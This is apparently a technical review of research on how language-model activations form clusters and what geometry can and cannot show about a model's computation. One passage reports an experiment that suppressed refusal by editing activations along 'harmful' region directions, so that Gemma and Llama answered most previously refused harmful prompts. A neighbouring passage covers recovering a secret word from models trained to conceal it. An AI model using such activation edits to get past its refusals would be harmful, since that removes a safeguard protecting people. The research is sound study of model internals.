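One prompt ended in "import java", and the unmodified model continued with ".io.InputStream". Patching in the centroid of a cluster that mostly contained the token "org" from similar lines of code changed the continuation to ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", as if the prompt had ended in "import org". The other prompt broke off mid-sentence, after "was". Patching in the centroid for sentence-final full stops made the model produce a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

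These centroids contain information that the remaining layers can use. The patch left the first 20 layers' activations for "java" unchanged, so later tokens could still attend to the original word there, yet the model wrote "org" code. But the experiment replaced almost everything about the activation, so it doesn't isolate a feature. The average of all "org" activations might have had the same effect without any clustering. It is also unclear whether the centroid worked by representing the word "org" or what usually follows it.

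The study reports only these two examples, with no success rate over many clusters and no comparison with random vectors. A more demanding test would use the different clusters for "in". If the "medical" centroid led to medical continuations and the "after a verb" centroid did not, this would show that the division between them affects the model's output.

### How many clusters follow the input word?

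*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) used UMAP to reduce the activations of 100,000 Wikipedia tokens to 50 dimensions, then clustered them with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and leaves out any point that does not belong to one. About 65% of tokens fell into a cluster in the early layers, but only about 40% did in later layers. K-means, by contrast, assigns every token to a cluster, so some of its boundaries may run through regions with no clear groups.

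A language model then judged whether each cluster was best explained by the input tokens, by the tokens that came next, or by both. These are the results over all layers:

| Best explanation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input tokens | 93.4% | 96.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Next tokens only | 0% | 0% |

This is the most direct evidence that clusters in varied text follow the input. The "both" category became more common towards the output, as one would expect if clusters gradually come to follow the prediction. However, the judgement may favour the input. A shared input is easy to notice, for example when all the marked words are "in", but a shared prediction is harder to notice because the actual text often continues with different words. Clusters also had to contain at least 50 tokens, so a word that made up less than one in 2,000 tokens could be clustered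 only with other words.

A cluster that follows the input can contain several different words, such as the names of months. The same judge described about 46% of Llama's clusters and 40% of Qwen's as semantic, and most of the others as syntactic.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, found that whether clusters mostly capture words or topics depends on the model. They divided 100 million Pile activations into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, starting from k-means centroids, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They called a region narrow if it concentrated on a particular word or pattern, such as the token "National", and broad if it covered a theme, such as film genres. As the number of regions grew, most became narrow in Gemma, but in Llama most stayed broad even at 32,000. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may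 contribute.

Words can also split by use when tokens are compared by something other than their activations. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) clustered 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, using vectors that describe how each attention head responds when a particular next token becomes more common in the training data. Many of the 510 clusters contain one token in one role. For example, the full stop has separate clusters for decimal points and sentence endings, and the asterisk has separate clusters for multiplication and formatting. About half of the clusters matched a feature from SAEs trained on a larger Pythia model. These clusters describe the token being predicted, so they do not show how activations group at the input.

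### K-means as an SAE with one active feature

K-means fits the SAE formula, b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ, if the directions are its centroids, b is zero, and exactly one f is 1 while the rest are 0. Even the choice of cluster resembles an SAE's first step. The squared distance from an activation x to a centroid c is

|x − c|² = |x|² − 2x·c + |c|²

The term |x|² is the same for every centroid, so the nearest centroid is the one with the highest x·c − ½|c|². This is a dot product plus a constant, which is also how an SAE scores its features. K-means then keeps only the top score.

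An informal experiment used this connection to ask how much SAEs gain by having many active features. It ran k-means with about 4,000 and 16,000 centroids on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. The measure was the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (sum of |x − x̂|²) / (sum of |x − mean|²)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, which for k-means is the nearest centroid. K-means explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs, while better SAEs often explain more than 90%. The first version of the result reported up to 90% for k-means, which only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched. The author corrected the formula after a reader could explain only 60% of the variance, or 72% with the original formula.

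Another reader repeated the comparison on GPT-2 with 3,072 centroids. K-means explained about 87%, and an SAE with 32 active features explained about 95%, so the extra features removed more than half of the error that k-means left.

These shares don't tell us whether activations form natural groups. The author also tried k-means on random data and got 70–85%, though without checking the code. If this is right, the random data can't have been noise spread evenly over all 512 dimensions. A result from information theory limits how well k centroids can explain new points from such noise in d dimensions:

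share explained ≤ 1 − k^(−2/d)

With 16,384 centroids and 512 dimensions, the limit is about 4%. It would reach 80% only if the noise were confined to about 12 dimensions. So either the random data varied mostly in a few dimensions, as real activations do, or the 80% figure is wrong. In the first case, k-means could score highly on real activations just because a few dimensions dominate the variance.

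The extremely long vectors at the first position of each text could have a similar effect. If the sample includes them, a single centroid can account for nearly all of them, and so for much of the variance. The Qwen study avoided this problem by leaving out the first position and scaling every activation to the same length.

### A thousand clusters or ten directions

A single active feature is a serious restriction when the text is varied. For example, the token "patients" at the end of a sentence in a medical paper is a noun, plural, medical and sentence-final. K-means either leaves out some of these properties or needs a separate cluster for this combination.

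Suppose tokens have ten yes-or-no properties that combine freely. K-means needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clusters, one for each combination, whereas an SAE needs only ten directions, one for each property. An eleventh property would require all 2,048 clusters of the Qwen study. With 20 properties, there are 1,048,576 combinations, more than the number of activations on which the study trained its clusters. Even if each of the 1,024 combinations of ten properties had its own cluster, a single property such as "plural" would be spread over 512 clusters.

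Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, derive a general limit of this kind. They define a concept as a set of examples and represent it by the examples on which certain SAE features are all active. If each concept needs its own combination of at most r features out of d, then

number of concepts ≤ C(d,1) + C(d,2) + … + C(d,r)

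where C(d,j) is the number of ways to choose j features from d. Ten features can represent at most ten concepts if each concept uses one feature, 175 if it can use up to three, and 1,023 if it can use up to ten. This is only an upper limit, since some features may never be active together.

Real text probably needs fewer than 1,024 clusters because properties don't combine freely. A drug code is hardly ever a verb, for example, so that combination doesn't need its own cluster. SAEs don't always separate properties neatly either, and some of their features respond to both senses of a word like "bank".

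Shafran and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving each region ten directions of its own. They describe an activation roughly as

x ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of the region, W contains its ten directions, and z gives the activation's position along them. In the region for "National", different directions separated sports leagues, commissions and registers of historic places. The word determined the region, and the context determined the position inside it.

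The model can use both parts. Shafran and colleagues changed activations in Gemma-2-2B and checked whether the model's answers changed as intended. The centres alone worked about as well as the full description for the continent, country or language associated with a name. For a task about the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when they used only the centres, so clustering alone would have missed much of the information.

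### Exemplar Partitioning

With k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead chooses a distance threshold. The first activation becomes an exemplar. Each later one joins the nearest exemplar if it is within the threshold, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The procedure stops when a whole batch, normally 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplars. Before measuring distances, Rumbelow subtracts a common centre and scales the activations to length 1.

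The order of the data affects the result. Take the numbers 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, with a maximum distance of 2:

| Order | Exemplars | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 6, 7, 4 | 1 and 6 | {1, 2} and {4, 6, 7} |
| 4, 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4, 1 and 7 | {4, 6}, {1, 2} and {7} |

Rumbelow measured this effect by building dictionaries of regions from the same text in five different orders and matching the regions across them. Large regions with tightly grouped members were fairly stable, with an average cosine of 0.80–0.83 between the means of matched regions. The average was about 0.6 for small or loose regions.

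At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the number of regions ranged from 203 to 20,295, depending on the distance allowed. With 203 regions, approximating each activation by the mean direction of its region, scaled to fit, explained 53% of the variance. Only about a fifth of these regions shared most of their top tokens with a feature from an SAE with 16,384 features. With 20,295 regions, 11% had such a match, and the regions matched only 7% of the SAE features. The two methods can therefore both produce interpretable groups, but different ones.

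A small experiment showed what happens as the regions become finer. Rumbelow used prompts such as "40 (blue) red", with different numbers and every ordered pair of two different colours out of red, blue and yellow. The activation came from the last token, so "red" was the input word and "blue" was context. The adjusted Rand index in this table measures agreement between two groupings, where 1 is perfect and chance agreement gives about 0:

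| Regions | Agreement with the last colour | Agreement with the pair of colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The coarsest regions exactly followed the input word, and finer ones split each word by context. No region at any level contained all the prompts with blue in brackets, although that colour clearly affected the activations. Rumbelow's explanation is that regions divide first by whatever contributes most to the activation and then by weaker properties, and that each division multiplies the number of regions. In text where the word contributes most, clusters will therefore look lexical at first, and properties shared by different words may never form their own cluster.

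### A test that word counts nearly pass

Exemplar Partitioning did well on AxBench, a benchmark that asks whether a text contains a given concept, such as biographical information about a person. For each of 500 concepts, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to choose the best region, then tested it on 72 others. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it:

| Method | Score |
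| --- | --- |
| Probe trained on labelled activations | 0.946 |
| Best region from Exemplar Partitioning | 0.937 |
| Classifier that sees only which words a text contains | 0.931 |
| Best SAE feature | 0.911 |

The regions beat the SAE features, but a classifier that used no activations did almost as well as the regions. Most of these concepts must be recognisable from their vocabulary, so the test can't show that the regions capture much beyond words. The score of 0.937 was also the best from ten versions of the method, and the others scored between 0.83 and 0.93.

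The test also used the regions' means as a list of directions, much like an SAE's, rather than using the regions as clusters. Rumbelow scored each text by the highest cosine between any of its activations and the chosen region's mean, regardless of which region each activation belonged to.

### Clusters when the token stays the same

Rumbelow's stronger evidence comes from activations at a fixed position. She collected 1,176 prompts asking for something harmful and 1,176 harmless ones, put them all in the same chat format and took the activation at the last token. This token is normally part of the format, so it should be the same for every prompt and can't explain any clusters.

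At the best layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at least 99% of harmful prompts fell into regions with no harmless prompts. In the versions without instruction tuning, the figure never exceeded 23% for Gemma and 53% for Llama. The prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the additional training. The tuned models also had more regions, but the difference remained when Rumbelow compared layers with similar numbers of regions.

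She also ran a lexical baseline, which the Qwen study lacked. K-means on the prompts' words and word pairs, with about the same number of clusters, put only 27% of harmful prompts into purely harmful groups. Vocabulary alone therefore doesn't explain the clusters, though the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and may also differ in style.

A word can shape the geometry without appearing in the text. Rumbelow examined 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it that other researchers had trained to give clues about a secret word without saying it. Using only two fixed tokens of the chat format, she looked for regions that the trained model reached but the original did not, and compared each region's mean with the vocabulary embeddings. In 17 of the models, at least one region had the secret word among its four closest matches, but choosing that region required knowing the word.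 A rule that considered only the two regions with the largest increase in use found the word in 13 models.

Rumbelow changed the activations to see whether the harmful regions affected refusal. At layer 14, she replaced the component of the activation along the means of the harmful regions with the corresponding component of the harmless average. Gemma then answered 28 of 32 harmful prompts that it had previously refused, and Llama answered 29 of 32. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The same change had much less effect at the layers whose clusters best separated harmful from harmless prompts, where Gemma answered only about seven prompts and Llama five.

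## What can geometry establish without an intervention?

Rumbelow's clusters separated harmful from harmless prompts best at layers where changing the activations had little effect on refusal. A plot showing clearly separated clusters therefore doesn't establish that the separation affects the output.

### Four claims about one plot

Suppose that a plot shows nouns in one cluster and verbs in another. It might support four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

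| Claim | Evidence for it | How that evidence can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at nouns and verbs differ | Distances within and between the classes, on matched samples | The difference may come from words that belong to only one class |
| Word class can be decoded | A probe that succeeds on new text | The probe may have learned the class of each word separately |
| Training produced the clusters | The same analysis finds no such clusters in a random network | Random weights on another scale might produce them |
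| The model uses the difference | Changing it changes the output as expected | The change may also have altered something else, such as the word |

The trained network's geometry alone can support only the first two claims. A later claim can be true even when an earlier one seems to fail, because a model can use a property that forms no visible clusters.

### Equal use, unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained four-layer MLPs to compute two features of the same 32-bit input. The easy feature was the value of one bit. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other bits were 1. The remaining 27 bits were irrelevant. The network computed a separate output for each feature directly from its last hidden layer.

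After training, the network got both features right on every new example. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature for around 5%. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right but did no better than chance on the hard one.

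A made-up example shows how this is possible. The hidden layer has two units, a and b. The easy output is 1 × a, where a is 3 or −3, and the hard output is 3 × b, where b is 1 or −1. A positive output means yes.

| | Values | Variance | Weight | Output | Change needed to flip the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy feature | 3 or −3 | 9 | 1 | 3 or −3 | More than 3 |
| Hard feature | 1 or −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 or −3 | More than 1 |

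K-means with k = 2 would split these activations by the easy feature, although both outputs are equally strong. The effect of two clusters depends on both the distance between them and how strongly later weights respond to the direction between them, and a plot doesn't include those weights.

Interventions on one of the real networks showed the same pattern. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Moving activations along the easy direction flipped the easy answer for every example without changing any hard answers. Moving them along the hard direction likewise flipped every hard answer. Very large changes along this direction also affected the easy answers, but smaller ones were enough to flip the hard answers, as in the example.

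In the same experiment, a linear classifier could recover the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. In the trained network, the variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. The movement of clusters away from each other during training therefore does not show that the network is still learning the property that separates them.

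Learning order explains part of the gap. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For instance, to check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, a network could compute "at least one" and "both" and subtract, or it could compute "only the first" and "only the second" and add. Either way, much of the variance belongs to intermediate steps rather than to the feature itself. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all variance tied to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

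How common a feature is also matters. Features that were present in 10% of examples had less variance than equally difficult features that were present in 50%. Some of this is arithmetic. If a share p of the activations lies in one group and the rest in another at distance D, the variance between the groups is

p(1 − p) · D²

If the mean activations of two word classes are a distance D apart, the difference between the means contributes a variance of 0.25D² for an even split and 0.09D² for a split of 10% to 90%. A rare word class can therefore account for little variance even if its activations are far from all the others.

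Transformers showed similar biases. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about generated English sentences. Near the output, the identity of the noun in a given role accounted for much more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural. They suggest this is because there are many possible answers for the noun but only two for its grammatical number. The same effect might partly explain why word identity accounts for so much of the variance in language models.

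The bias towards easy features is not universal. In the same transformers, sentence structure dominated the last layer of the encoder, the part that reads the input. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour first. With one common training method and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the MLPs were slightly biased towards the hard feature. So no fixed correction can turn a feature's share of variance into a measure of its importance.

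Interventions don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to change. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that every test of the easy feature could succeed while the hard one goes unnoticed. They also give an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer uses the information at every step, but nobody without the key could find it by looking for clusters or training a simple probe. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way, partly because such calculations are very slow. Still, the example shows that a system may use a property even when researchers can't find it in the geometry.

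### Counting characters on a curve

In one well-studied case, geometry and intervention agree, and the property involved begins as a lexical feature. Many emails and code files have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will end, a model needs to know how many characters the line already contains, but its input consists of tokens, not characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

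The count starts with the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. In the first layer, five attention heads then estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each head attends to that line break for a certain number of tokens and then shifts its attention to the tokens that follow it. This indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head multiplies that number by the average token length, about 4 characters, and corrects the result if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. For n tokens, this approximates the sum

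total length = 4n + (length₁ − 4) + (length₂ − 4) + … + (lengthₙ − 4)

For example, ten tokens give an estimate of 40 characters, but if they average 4.5 characters, the correction should raise it to 45. The five heads together predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Adding heads from the second layer raised this to 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among them. Averaging over many words at each count removed most of the variation due to the words, so the 95% does not mean that the count accounts for most of the variance in single activations. K-means on the raw activations might well not have revealed the curve.

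A linear probe had already predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This shows that the count rises steadily along one direction, but the counts could still lie on a curve, just as height rises steadily along a spiral staircase even though the stairs turn.

The curve is useful because the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at each line break. An attention head compares vectors by their dot product. If count i and width w were single numbers, the product would be i × w, which has no peak where the two are close. A simplified version with both on a circle, at 2° per character, works better. Suppose that a head turns the count forward by 10°, or 5 characters. The dot product is then

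cos(2° × (w − i − 5))

This is largest when 5 characters remain, whatever the line width. In a 50-character line, it is 1 after 45 characters and 0.64 after 20. Several such heads have different offsets, and their combined output gives a finer estimate of the space left. Near the end of the network, the space left and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

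Gurnee and colleagues tested this account in three ways. They first removed the dimensions that contain the count from one early layer and, for comparison, removed the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

The second test changed the count itself. In one prompt, the last word, "called", ended 42 characters into the line, and the next word would have been "aluminum". The researchers changed the activation as follows:

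new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for another count

They did this in three early layers and adjusted the word before "called" to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve in the activation at "called" was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

The third test changed only the text of the prompt. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in certain code files. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt, those heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs tested lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few with strong effects were mostly code symbols, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

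Together these tests are strong evidence that the model uses the count. The evidence that the count comes from token length is less direct, since it rests on tracing the heads' weights rather than on changing the length information in the embeddings. Still, this case is very different from that of the frozen picture embeddings, where length formed clear clusters but nobody had shown that the layers above used it.

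The project also shows how hard it is to choose what to test. The researchers first tried probing and patching without much success, because they were looking for a mixture of position and line width that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress only after a method related to the sparse autoencoder revealed separate features for position and line width.

### Small changes and sudden jumps

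The model's response to a change in an activation need not be proportional to the size of the change. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations at the last tokens of two prompts, A and B, after the first layer. They replaced the activation in the first prompt with

A + α(B − A)

and raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step they measured how far the final activation had moved from its original value.

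Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a model's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the parts where the output hardly changes stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper over the course of training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost evenly, so stable regions pass the random-baseline test. They appeared in several families of models, but not in Gemma.

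By contrast, when the prompts had similar meanings, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that both activations probably lie in the same region. This is plausible, but they divided each curve by its own total change, so its shape doesn't show whether that change was small. The contrast between similar and different pairs was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

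Stable regions group activations by the model's response, whereas k-means draws boundaries halfway between centroids. Two activations could be far apart in the same stable region, or close together on opposite sides of a jump in the response. Moving activations across k-means boundaries and looking for jumps would show how often the two kinds of boundary coincide.

We can't tell from the regions which property of the activation matters. The two house prompts differ only in their last word, so moving from A to B gradually replaces "very" with "in", but also changes the word's class and the likely continuations. The regions also make a failed intervention ambiguous. If a small change along a direction has no effect, the model may not use that direction, or the activation may not have reached a boundary.

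### What a cluster mean replaces

In the Qwen study, patching in a cluster's centroid made the model continue "import java" as if the input were "import org". The patch replaced the whole vector, including the word's identity, so the result doesn't show which part of the centroid the later layers used.

In a toy example, an activation has three coordinates, one each for the word, its class and its topic. The activation for "walk" as a noun is (4, 1, 2), and the centroid of a cluster of verbs is (−3, −1, 0).

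| Intervention | Result | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the activation with the centroid | (−3, −1, 0) | Word, class and topic |
| Change only the class coordinate | (4, −1, 2) | Class |

If the model continues the text as it would after a verb, only the second intervention links this to word class, because with the first, the model might be responding to different words.

Subtracting one centroid and adding another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the counts, keeps whatever is particular to the original activation. It worked well there because all sorts of words occur at every count, so the centroids for two counts average over much the same mixture of words. The centroids of a noun cluster and a verb cluster average over different words, so a patch made from their difference would also add the differences between those words. A cleaner direction would come from words that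 belong to both classes, by subtracting the average for "walk" as a noun from the average for "walk" as a verb, and doing the same for other such words.

Several controls would make the result more convincing. Random changes of the same size should have less effect. Predictions unrelated to word class should stay the same, and Lampinen and colleagues checked this by flipping one feature and looking at the other. Patching in the same word's average activation from another cluster would also help, because the word itself then couldn't explain the difference.

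Even a successful, well-controlled intervention shows only that the model can respond to the change. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention can overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour. Removing the feature, as well as adding it, would help show whether the model depends on it when processing ordinary text.

### Can similarity determine content?

Even a successful intervention leaves open what a cluster represents. Philosophers debated a closely related question in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed that what a network's state represents, its content, depends on its position in the space of possible activations, so nearby states have similar content. In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that the proposal only makes sense if two networks, or two people, have spaces with the same dimensions. To know whether they do, we would have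 to know whether the dimensions mean the same thing, which is the kind of question the theory was supposed to answer.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare the distances between activations instead. We run the same inputs through two networks, calculate the distance between every pair of activations in each, and correlate the two lists. If one network places red, yellow and blue at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another, and another places them at 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1, even when the first network has three units and the second has ten.

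Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five colours, which gives 196,251 pairs of samples. The networks received the light measurements in four different codes, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the sense organs of different species. Networks trained on the same code had correlations above 0.87. For three of the codes, networks trained on different codes also had correlations above 0.8, but this is less impressive because the distances between the coded inputs were already correlated at about 0.6 or more. Networks trained on the fourth code, which only numbered the samples, matched the others less well.

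A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the larger networks, those trained on the same code had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other. Their correlation with the distances between the inputs was only 0.2–0.3, so they had not simply copied the geometry of the input. Networks trained on different codes now had a correlation of only about 0.3 with each other, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

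The method removes one obstacle, since it can compare two spaces even if they have different numbers of dimensions or the meanings of those dimensions are unknown. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answered that this solves a different problem. The dimensions of a network's space are its units, whereas the dimensions of a space of meanings would be properties such as hardness or colour. Comparing distances may tell us how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but not how people with different beliefs can share a concept. For example, it doesn't tell us whether you and I have similar concepts of Nebraska if you know how far it is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* also argues that the colour networks can't settle this problem.

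They object more generally that things are similar only in some respect. Cats resemble leopards because both are felines, and leopards resemble explosions because both are dangerous, but cats don't resemble explosions. Hierarchical clustering by nearest members could still group all three. Fodor and Lepore add that a small difference can matter a great deal. A landscape may look very similar with and without a tiger in it, and much of the point of cognition is to tell the two apart.

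Lampinen and colleagues found a real example in 2024 when they compared networks by correlating distances, essentially as Laakso and Cottrell had done. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. So neither a high nor a low correlation establishes whether two networks compute the same thing. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues likewise attribute some contradictory comparisons between brains and networks to mistaken inferences about mechanism.

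### Labelling a cluster

Laakso and Cottrell's method also assumes that we know which input produced each point. We can't work this out from distances alone. If three colours are all equally far apart, swapping any two of them leaves every distance unchanged. For language models, we know which token produced each activation, but not which shared property makes the tokens a cluster. A group containing "October" and "March" might be month names, capitalised nouns or words that often come before a number, and the distances are the same under all three descriptions.

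Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, looks for the missing information in the network's task. On this account, a cluster represents a property that its members share, that distinguishes them from the members of other clusters, and that is relevant to the correct output. The network must also handle new examples correctly because they have that property. Shea cites a well-known but unpublished story about a network trained to find tanks in photographs. It did well until the researchers tried new photographs. All the original pictures of tanks had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to detect the light. The label "tank" would therefore have been wrong, even though it fitted every training picture in the cluster.

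Shea's conditions depend on what the outputs mean, which in these networks comes from the people who train them. The conditions are also harder to apply to next-word prediction, where many properties are relevant to the output. For example, whether a word is a month and whether it often precedes a number both help to predict the next word. Words that have only one of these properties can help to decide which one a cluster should be labelled with. "Chapter" and "page" often come before a number but are not months, so if they fall into the same cluster as "October", "months" is the wrong label.
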